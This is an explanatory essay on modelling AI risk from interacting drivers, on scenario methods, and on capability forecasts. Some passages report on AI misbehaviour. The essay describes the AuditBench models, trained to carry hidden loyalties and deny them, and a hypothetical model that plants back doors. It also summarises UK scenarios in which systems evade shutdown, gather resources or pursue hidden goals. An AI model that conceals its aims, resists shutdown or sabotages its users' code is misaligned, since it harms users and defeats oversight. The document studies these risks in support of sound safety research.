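# How interacting uncertainties shape AI's future risks, and what this means for deployment policy

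## Why an AI system's risk depends on its circumstances

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm when people misuse them, when they fail by accident, or when they act in ways that their operators neither intended nor can stop. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. Both probability and severity depend on what the system can do, but also on who uses it, what those people want, and how prepared everyone else is.

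Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure only capability, meaning what a system can do. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. A test score is one input to a risk estimate, which also needs to account for how attackers behave, what their targets are like and how the system could lead to damage.

### One model in two worlds

Suppose a company trains a model called Kestrel that finds security flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. In one scenario, the company offers forty vetted security teams monitored online access to Kestrel. Software vendors have spent the ten months since they were notified fixing the flaws it found, and governments warn each other about attacks. In the other scenario, anyone can download Kestrel's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, from a public site. Hospitals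 and water companies learned of the model on the day it appeared. Two rival states each believe the other is ahead, and both are pressing their agencies to use Kestrel before testing it.

Kestrel is the same file in both worlds, so any test an engineer runs on the file alone will give the same result in each, even though the expected damage is very different.

A *driver* is a factor that shapes AI's future and whose course is uncertain. Five of them matter most for cases like this one:

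- Capability is what AI systems can do, and how reliably.
- Model access is who can use a model, at what price, and whether they can download and alter it (anyone can do so with an *open-weight* model, like Kestrel in the second world).
- Cooperation is how far states and companies share information and keep to common rules instead of racing one another.
- Security is how well developers protect their models against theft and misuse, and how well everyone else can withstand an attack.
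- Adoption is how widely people and organisations use AI, and for how much that matters.

The UK government used a similar list to write its scenarios of AI's future. A *configuration* is a combination of states, one for each driver, such as a very capable system that is open to all, with rivals racing, defenders unready and hospitals already dependent on AI. The *risk context* includes only the circumstances outside the system that help determine how much harm it can do. A *deployment policy* is the set of rules a developer or government uses to decide whether to make a system available, to whom and with which safeguards.

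Model access is partly a policy choice and partly a driver of risk. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term planning from the American research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) separate the uncertainties that decision-makers cannot control from the levers they can pull. Access is a lever because Kestrel's developer chooses who may use Kestrel. It is also a driver because the developer does not choose whether a thief copies the parameters or a competitor gives away an equally good model. Even when a model is available to download, some people may be unable to use it in practice. *When Openness Fails* (2025) argues that openness depends on the intended audience, whose skills and money determine whether they can adapt a model to their needs, and that it changes over time.

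### Interaction and dependence

Two different things can go on between drivers, and people often run them together. *Interaction* means that the effect of one driver on risk differs with the state of another. Invented figures for Kestrel, in some common unit of expected harm per year, show it:

| Expected harm | Defenders prepared | Defenders unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Few have access | 1 | 3 |
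| Anyone can download | 4 | 20 |

Opening the model to everyone adds 3 units of harm if defenders are prepared and 17 if they are not. Writing H for harm, interaction is present whenever

H(open, unprepared) − H(few, unprepared) ≠ H(open, prepared) − H(few, prepared).

So the question "how much does open access add to the risk?" has no single answer.

*Dependence* concerns probabilities and has nothing to do with how bad any outcome is. It means that the state of one driver changes the probability of another's state. A second invented table gives the *joint probability* of each cell, that is, the probability that both drivers are in the given states at once:

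| Probability | Defenders prepared | Defenders unprepared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few have access | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Anyone can download | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the drivers were independent, every cell would hold 0.25, the product of its row and column totals. Dependence is present whenever

P(open and unprepared) ≠ P(open) × P(unprepared).

Two drivers of risk can be linked because one affects the other. For example, a sudden public release can deprive defenders of time they needed. Drivers can also be linked by a common cause. States in a hurry may both release models early and neglect defence, even though neither causes the other.

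Interaction and dependence can each occur without the other, but they do the most damage together. Multiplying each cell's harm by its probability and adding the results gives an expected harm of 9.1. If the drivers were independent, with a probability of 0.25 in every cell, it would be 7.0. Each driver's overall probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the dependence between them. Changing the 20 to a 6 removes the interaction, because open access then adds 3 units of harm whatever the defenders have done. Expected harm is then 3.5 with or without dependence. Dependence would still raise the chance of the worst cell from 25 to 40 per cent, which matters to anyone who cares more about worst cases than averages.

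Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of events. Interactions within a single driver of risk are also poorly understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, notes that capabilities may combine in ways that nobody yet understands well, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a danger threshold, even when people have agreed on the threshold.

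### Risk and deep uncertainty

The tables above contain eight numbers that no one could supply for a real model. How serious that is depends on why they are unavailable.

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, and by pooling them it gets rid of most of the uncertainty. Knight's "uncertainty" covers situations too unusual to put into any such group. (His "risk" is therefore a narrower word than the safety engineer's.)

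Knight thought the boundary between risk and uncertainty was blurred. Even opinions about one-off events show some regularity when grouped, and a person facing a single decision will express a guess as odds and treat it like any other probability. An analyst can say there is a 30 per cent chance of a race between two states, but there is no record of similar cases to support that number.

Lempert and colleagues go further and say that *deep uncertainty* exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the causal model that connects the main driving forces, the probabilities of the important variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. Two ministries may each hold a precise probability that Kestrel will cause a blackout, but if their figures are 1 and 40 per cent and no evidence can reconcile them, the government as a whole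 faces deep uncertainty. The philosopher Casey Helgeson adds in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018) that standard decision theory starts from a finished table of actions, states of the world and consequences, but in practice someone must first work out which actions and states belong in it.

Some parts of AI's future fall under risk in Knight's sense. An email provider can count how many phishing messages per million slip past its filter. A developer can give a model the same thousand dangerous requests every night and record how often it complies. But these figures hold only while the set-up stays the same, which may not be long. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that many applications run on models that an outside supplier can update at any time, and that prompts, connected tools and how users work strongly affect what a model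 does.

There is deep uncertainty about whether rival states will race or cooperate, because history offers only a few loose analogies and no set of comparable cases. There is also deep uncertainty about how far a rise in capability leads to a rise in harm, because specialists disagree about the causal model itself. People disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against earlier medical benefits because their values differ, and more data would not settle that dispute. Future capability is only partly a matter of deep uncertainty. Researchers can measure past progress, but it is much less clear whether the trend will continue and what it would mean outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale up to the most serious cases, in which people lose control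 of an AI system.

Deep uncertainty about a risk is easy to mistake for evidence that the risk is low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing experiments on how well they measure what they claim to measure and how far their results apply to real use. It rated the overall plausibility of loss of control as weak, but attributes this rating to immature tests and warns against treating it as a finding of low risk.

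### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, a model cannot be safe or unsafe in itself. Their argument is mainly about misuse. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on what the user will do with the answer. The model receives the request but not the user's plans, so any rule for refusing must either let harmful uses through or block many innocent ones.

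Phishing is a clear example of how an AI system's risk depends on its circumstances. A phishing email is an ordinary email asking someone to click a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never processes, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all. According to a similar argument from 2024, information about biological weapons was already on the internet, the hard steps were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result, and most questions a would-be attacker might ask were about biology in general. Disinformation need not be false either. In one body of research, true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false content did. A model that never produced a falsehood could still summarise true stories for someone who later presented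 them in a misleading way.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, where attacks arrive. For example, they think email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses can do more against phishing than a model's refusals. They also want assessors to ask about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already possible without it. They and their collaborators judged that open models add little risk through automated detection of software flaws but substantial risk through sexual images made without consent.

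The verdict on software flaws shows how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was calling for continuous monitoring of systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in case they could power fully autonomous cyber agents. This does not refute the method, since marginal risk compares a system with its surroundings, and an assessor has to redo the comparison when either changes.

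Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim. Some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and training a model to refuse to produce it makes sense. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures without a malicious user. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help in choosing between them.

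Hidden goals make the objection much harder to dismiss. The case about misuse assumes that any bad intention is the user's. If training has left a model with an unintended tendency that ordinary questioning does not reveal, an honest user with a harmless request can trigger harm. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them further not to admit it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. Using conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent, but most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The gain largely disappeared for models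 that had learned it from examples and then received the stricter training against admissions.

The experiment shows that a model's parameters can contain a dangerous tendency that a fairly thorough search fails to find. It doesn't measure how often such tendencies arise unplanned, because the researchers planted every one. Even these tendencies depended partly on the setting. The researchers trained the models to show them while playing a fictitious assistant, and the tests told the models to play that assistant. Some of the behaviours appeared only when particular subjects came up.

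Google DeepMind has argued that one of its models was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes the argument for covering "internal deployment" without details of which teams would use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. The argument also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes the tools and long-term memory attached to it. Outsiders need these details to judge how much the model could achieve if it had a hidden aim.

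Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds for misuse, because testing a model in isolation cannot certify that people will not do harm with it. For hidden goals the reply holds, because describing a model's surroundings cannot replace examining the model. Suppose Kestrel had a hidden tendency to leave a back door in the repairs it writes for one country's software. Vetting the users would not remove that tendency, and the forty security teams would install the back doors in good faith. But the developer could notice the pattern in its logs and withdraw the model. If Kestrel were free to download, the developer could only publish a warning and hope that everyone with a copy read it.

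## How the drivers are combined into scenarios

The story of Kestrel used only two worlds, chosen for their contrast. A government planning for AI needs to consider more than two, with some assurance that they aren't just the first that came to mind. But even a handful of drivers with a few states each yields thousands of configurations, far more than anyone can plan for.

A *scenario* is a description of one possible future, not a prediction. It usually combines a configuration with a narrative about how it came about and what it is like to live in. Much of the work of building scenarios is deciding which configurations to write narratives for.

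### Morphological analysis

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky pioneered *general morphological analysis*, a way of laying out all the combinations of a problem's parts when no common scale exists for measuring them. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, describes the modern version, in which a computer does the bookkeeping. Applied to AI's future, and with a final step that scenario writers add, it runs as follows:

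1. List the drivers that matter most and are least certain.
2. Give each driver a few states, such as "a few companies control access" and "anyone can download the best models".
3. Form every combination of one state per driver.
4. Compare the states two at a time, strike out each pair that cannot coexist, and delete every configuration that contains it.
5. Choose a few surviving configurations that differ from one another, and write a narrative for each.

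Step 4 makes the method workable. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives the arithmetic. With N drivers of v states each, there are

v^N configurations, but only ½N(N − 1) × v² pairs of states.

Six drivers with five states each therefore produce 5⁶ = 15,625 configurations. The same six drivers can be paired in 15 ways, and each pairing has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of states, so a panel has 375 judgements to make. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 31 hours and the configurations about 1,300. The gap widens with every driver added:

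| Drivers (five states each) | Configurations | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 150 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 250 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 375 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 525 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 700 |

Checking pairs of states eliminates many configurations at once, because one impossible pair rules out every configuration that contains it. With six drivers of five states each, every impossible pair rules out 5⁴ = 625 configurations. Ritchey reports that the check typically reduces the number of configurations by 90 or even 99 per cent. For six drivers, that would still leave between about 150 and 1,600, so scenario writers need the last step.

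One reason to strike out a pair is that its two parts contradict each other logically. When Swedish planners reviewed their bomb shelter programme in the 1990s, one option was to build only in the largest cities and another was to give everyone in Sweden shelter of the same quality, and no policy could do both. Another reason is that the pair conflicts with what people know about the world. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, earthquakes could be paired with better building codes but not with prevention, since nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Judgements of this second kind become outdated when the technology changes, which is a problem when the method is applied to AI.

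The remaining reason for ruling out a pair is that people find it undesirable. Ritchey advises using this reason with care and labelling it clearly. It can lead people to delete the future that most needs a plan, as when someone strikes out "anyone can download the best models" together with "misuse is severe" on the ground that no responsible government would let it happen.

A panel can also delete too many combinations by mistake. Ritchey tells panels to strike out a pair only if the two drivers constrain each other directly, not through a third driver. Suppose a panel believes that very high capability rules out close cooperation between states, and that open hostility between states rules out good security. Very high capability and good security may then look incompatible. But if there is a middle level of cooperation, wary but polite, that is compatible with both, then a very capable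 system can be well secured in a consistent scenario. If the panel also struck out the pairing of very high capability with good security, it would count the same concerns twice and wrongly remove that scenario.

The surviving combinations are useful even before anyone writes them into stories. A user can fix one or two drivers and have the software show which states of the others remain possible, which a set of five finished narratives doesn't allow. For example, a regulator could set access to "anyone can download" and see which levels of security are left.

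### What a check of pairs misses

Three states can be compatible in pairs but inconsistent as a set. One example is the combination of the highest capability, models that anyone can download, and rare, minor misuse. The most capable systems could be open to all if everyone put up with a lot of misuse. They could coexist with rare misuse if a few careful companies kept them behind monitored services. Open models could coexist with rare misuse if they were too weak to do much damage. A panel would pass all three pairs, each time by assuming something about the third driver that contradicts the full combination. Checking triples might catch the problem, but six drivers with five states each produce 2,500 triples.

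A yes-or-no check on each pair also misses mild doubts that add up. Every configuration of six drivers contains 15 pairs, and a panel may find each pair slightly odd but allowable. The configuration would then pass, even though it could be very improbable as a whole. Ritchey improves on this by letting panels record how compatible a pair is, but a degree of compatibility is not a probability, so the surviving configurations still have no joint probability.

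The check also leaves out cause and direction. Panel members may consider causes when they judge a pair, but the matrix records only their verdict. If they judge "states distrust each other" consistent with "AI systems are insecure", the matrix does not record whether distrust makes developers careless, accidents make states suspicious, or something else causes both. A government would want to act differently in each case. Nor does the check show whether two outcomes interact in the sense defined in the previous section. Open access and unprepared defenders are consistent with each other, and their combination made Kestrel so harmful.

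### How the UK government chose five futures in 2023

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) combines morphological analysis with expert workshops. The office built the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and published them in April 2025.

Desk research and workshops first produced 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether developers could interpret their models and how much companies would invest. The office grouped these into five drivers: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. For each driver it then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which it admits was unrealistically binary. Five drivers with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly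 implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the five judged diverse and interesting enough became the final scenarios. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and reviews.

Five drivers with two states each have 40 pairs of states but only 32 configurations, so a panel could have checked every configuration faster than every pair. Comparing pairs does force people to say which two states they think cannot occur together. But ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 configurations, so a single misjudgement would eliminate a quarter of the possible futures.

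The grouping of drivers also limited which scenarios the set could include. In 2023, the "open access" outcome combined more open-source developers with lower investment per model and lower computing requirements. The opposite outcome combined control by large companies with high investment and scarce inputs. Neither outcome fit a model that was expensive to train but that its maker then gave away, and later checks cannot recover a combination that the listed outcomes exclude.

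The office also left out any new UK government policies, so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own ideas, and it left out futures that were largely benign. Both choices are reasonable for stress-testing, but they mean that the share of gloomy scenarios doesn't show how likely a gloomy future is. The expert vote doesn't show this either, because the experts were choosing futures worth exploring.

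### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. The office says it used the same methodology, but it reports the narrowing from 32 to 13 to 5 only for the original set. For the update, it kept most of the framework, rewrote the evidence and the narratives, and tested them in workshops and peer review.

There are now six drivers. The office separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are different questions. It also moved limits on computing power and data from access to capability. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each driver:

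| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each scale covers the range that the office considers plausible by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 still means that people use AI widely. At a cooperation score of 5, states still compete and build military AI, but they agree on shared standards for governing it. For access, 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise the best systems, and 5 means that many compete and anyone can afford to use their systems. A high score for labour displacement means that AI mostly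 replaces workers instead of helping them.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score. In both, AI writes almost all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it struggles with open-ended work and occasionally needs people to step in. In Slow Burn, an AI agent may surprise its operator by deleting emails. Attackers often use AI, but defenders use it to find and fix flaws, and they generally keep up.

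The Open Frontier scenario is much more dangerous. Open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and users can easily strip out their safeguards. Criminal groups and states run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, and some of these systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown attempts. The scenario also has benefits, as businesses adapt cheap open models to their own needs, outsiders can examine how the models work, and countries such as the UK depend less on the United States.

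The contrast between Slow Burn and Open Frontier shows that equal capability can go with very unequal risk, but not how much of the difference comes from access. Open Frontier also has weaker defence, wider adoption, a different level of labour displacement and a more divided world. In the table of harms for Kestrel, Slow Burn resembles the cell with few users and prepared defenders, and Open Frontier resembles the cell with open access and unprepared defenders. No scenario matches the other two cells, so the comparison cannot show whether access and preparedness interact. To isolate the effect of access, an analyst would need a scenario like 1-5-4-1-1-3, which is Slow Burn with open access to the models and every other driver unchanged. A consistency check would be needed to determine whether such a world is coherent.

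Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the other pair of scenarios with equal AI capability. In both, AI can do most remote work tasks and complete projects that would take an experienced human a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and unemployment stays stable. Computing shortages, law and custom keep people involved in most tasks, and allied countries share safety standards, though compliance is partial and hard to confirm. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and open-weight models lag by around 18 months. Firms automate rapidly, only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

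Security hardly differs between these two futures (5 and 4), so the main damage in Transformation Economy comes from systems that mostly do what their operators want. Splitting adoption and displacement into separate drivers makes it possible to score Augmented Growth, which has high adoption and low displacement. The 2023 framework could not score that combination because it treated use and its effects on jobs as a single driver.

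### What the five scenarios leave out

In the worked example, six drivers scored from 1 to 5 give 15,625 possible configurations, and the office describes five of them as scenarios. Each scenario contains 15 pairs of scores, one for each pair of drivers. No pair of scores appears in more than one scenario, so the five cover 75 of the 375 possible pairs. This is the most that five scenarios can cover, but it leaves out the other 300.

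Several missing combinations matter for deployment policy, including top capability with strong cooperation and top capability with good security. Top capability appears only in Take-Off, where security and cooperation both have the lowest score. In this scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, the United States and China are in an arms race, and the leading system has hidden goals that it acquired in training and now controls critical systems. The set has no case with equally high capability in better circumstances, so it cannot support the conclusion that extreme capability leads to disaster, though a reader could easily draw it.

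The 2023 set also allowed a comparison between two scenarios with top capability. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", access scored 5 and safety 1, while in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", access scored 1 and safety 4. In the new edition, the office merged the two into Take-Off because their themes overlapped, and gave it an access score of 2. Readers who want a scenario in which the most powerful systems are free to download now have to use the 2023 edition or write their own.

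Neither edition has a scenario that combines the highest capability with strong cooperation. In 2026 the office put something close to it in a separate exercise on shocks, where one suggested question is what would happen if industry safety standards won support everywhere. But a government deciding whether to spend years negotiating an agreement on advanced AI needs a full scenario to know what the agreement would achieve if capability rose sharply.

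A configuration may be missing from the set because a panel thought it incoherent, because experts found others more interesting, or because it would require a policy that the office had ruled out in advance. Its absence is therefore not evidence that it is unlikely. The office does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several and perhaps move from one to another.

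### Scores and evidence

The scores are judgements about imagined futures by experts in government, universities and companies. They are a useful record of what these experts considered coherent, but they contain no observations of what happens when one driver changes.

The scores for labour displacement generally rise with AI capability. They are 1 and 3 where capability is lowest, 2 and 4 where it is in the middle, and 5 where it is highest. This pattern reflects the office's assumptions and is not evidence that more capable AI displaces more workers. The office generally assumed that higher capability would bring higher adoption, and it expects more displacement where both are high. It also notes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access were tightly restricted or if law and custom got in the way, and that fewer jobs might then disappear. None of the five scenarios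 includes this combination.

The security driver mixes a cause, how well safeguards and defences work, with the damage that results when they fail. The low end of its scale includes severe and widespread malfunctions and misuse, so a scenario with a security score of 1 involves a great deal of harm by definition. An analyst who wanted to test whether good safeguards reduce harm would need to score the two separately.

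Small differences between scores deserve little weight because the scores are not always consistent. Slow Burn's access score is 3 in the scenario's heading but 2 in an annex that compares the editions. Some of the chart descriptions also differ from the headings by about a point.

The office says in its glossary that the axes should be independent of one another, yet it also publishes a table of how each driver influences the rest. These are consistent if "independent" means only that the drivers are different things, so that a scenario writer may set each one separately. It cannot mean statistical independence, because then the probability of a configuration would be the product of six separate probabilities. Ritchey even thinks that some overlap between drivers is good for a policy model. The bomb shelter contradiction was found because one list of options came from a study of cost and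 feasibility and the other from a government programme. If someone had tidied the lists beforehand, the contradiction would have stayed hidden.

### A survey in place of a workshop

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey tried to combine the drivers more quantitatively. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents thought AI that can do most human cognitive tasks would most likely arrive in 20 to 40 years, whereas Take-Off puts something more powerful in 2029. The method is still instructive, partly because of its flaws.

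The manuscript divides AI's future into 14 dimensions, its term for drivers. They include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the type of race between states, the strength of international governance, and who develops the first advanced system. Each dimension has three or four conditions, and multiplying these numbers gives 15,116,544 configurations. The manuscript puts the total number of conditions at 47, but the numbers it multiplies (four fours and ten threes) add up to 46. The discrepancy matters because adding a forty-seventh condition to a dimension with three would raise the number of configurations to more than 20 million.

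The field was too large for a panel to discuss, so the researchers used a survey. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. The survey drew 79 sets of answers on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which some respondents found too speculative. The researchers acknowledge that the sample has a strong Western bias.

The likelihood ratings do not add up as probabilities should. On average, respondents gave 42 per cent to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66 per cent to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43 per cent to it taking more than 40 years. These ratings total 151 per cent, although at most one of the three outcomes can happen. It is safer to read them as scores for how plausible respondents found each condition on its own.

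The survey also asked about conditions one at a time, and the researchers averaged the ratings of two conditions to get a value for the pair. Human-level general AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition, in which governments and companies race to develop it, had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. But two things can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens at all, so the pair's probability can be at most 0.51, even if the ratings are taken as true probabilities. If the two conditions were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. Depending on how they are related, it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.51. Averaging leaves out this relationship, which is what a study of combinations most needs to find out.

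Finally, an algorithm sorted the pairs into clusters with similar values for likelihood and impact. The researchers chose four clusters and wrote a scenario for each. In the mildest, *Balancing Act*, progress is slow, AI is weak and countries are inward-looking. In *Accelerating Change*, large companies grow more powerful than states, and in *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, intelligence emerges from many connected systems. In *Emergence*, progress is sudden, a single programme controls the technology, and an arms race is under way.

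*Emergence* looks a good deal like Take-Off, but it would be too generous to count them as two independent studies arriving at the same dangerous combination, because the algorithm grouped conditions by how similar their scores were. A sudden transition and control by a single programme both scored very high for impact, which is enough to push them towards the same cluster whether or not they tend to occur together. *Emergence* is therefore closer to a list of what respondents feared most than to a combination whose parts had been tested against one another.

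Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the questionnaire ratings, and report 0.96 between capability and risk and −0.76 between risk and governance. They suggest that such figures show how a change in one part of the system could influence another, but the 0.96 does not measure the effect of more capable AI on risk. A positive correlation means that ratings for two items rose and fell together, which could happen because respondents thought that one thing causes the other, or because some people gave high ratings to everything. The researchers also averaged each respondent's ratings of all the capability conditions, from barely improved systems to human-level AI, so a high average does not mean that the respondent expected high capability.

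A survey could do better by asking about combinations directly: "If the leading systems reach human level by 2035, how likely is it that the United States and China will have a working safety agreement?" The answers would still be judgements, but at least they would be about how the drivers depend on each other. People would need to answer a great many such questions.

### Sets with fewer drivers

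Some organisations avoid having thousands of configurations by varying fewer drivers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published AI trajectories in 2026 that vary only capability. The Government Office for Science does something similar in an annex, which sets out its three levels of capability without the rest of the scenarios. A set like this is easy to explain and update, and it suits questions such as what schools should teach if AI can soon do most office work. But it doesn't distinguish Slow Burn from Open Frontier. A government that tested its cyber defences against capability alone would make the same preparations whether or not defenders could keep up.

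RAND's visions of a future with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks) are instead based on how centralised AGI development is and on the balance of power between states. Drivers of that kind would separate Slow Burn from Open Frontier, and Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. They would be less able to separate Transformation Economy from Take-Off, which have almost the same scores on those drivers (1 and 2 on access, and 1 each on cooperation). Yet AI systems generally do as they are told in one of these futures and secretly work against the people who run them in the other.

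The right number of drivers depends on the decision. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high capability and varied the other drivers. A developer deciding whether to release a model's parameters needs to include access and defenders' readiness, and probably cooperation, because a rival may release a model first and make the decision moot. Three drivers with three states each give 27 configurations, few enough for a team to read them all and catch inconsistent combinations of three states that checking pairs would miss.

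## Why forecasts of single drivers do not give a forecast of the whole

Multiplying the probabilities from separate forecasts of each driver does not reliably show how likely each of the 27 configurations is. Even excellent forecasts of each driver would leave out how the drivers depend on one another, and that alone can change a configuration's probability tenfold. In addition, existing forecasts of capability disagree by decades, and hardly anyone forecasts access or cooperation.

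### Forecasts of capability

Forecasters predict capability far more often than any other driver. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (those with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

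Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The date of 2050 is the experts' median if AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80 per cent likely. Their figures therefore imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 per cent. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert sees a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065.

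The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects things to move much faster. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had published the earlier dates only three months before.

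| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2030 |

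Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A company could stop needing programmers long before AI outdoes the best lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a single survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions don't explain everything, though. The review also finds that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

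The missing conditions in the table matter even more for anyone who wants to combine forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had never made clear whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of the forecasts had assumed no slowdown. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible choice, but it means they forecast capability only for a world where nobody agrees to hold back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines get longer if laboratories or governments act together to limit the pace. An analyst who wanted the probability of both an automated coder by 2028 and a strong international agreement to slow AI down could not get it by multiplying the group's probability of the first by someone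 else's probability of the second, because the group's figure assumes no slowdown.

Forecasts moved again in November 2026, on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Kokotajlo now says that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, seems to be coming in 2027 after all. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Meanwhile, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam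 uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap between that work and the forecasts widened from June to October.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent probability and the experts in the field 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests.

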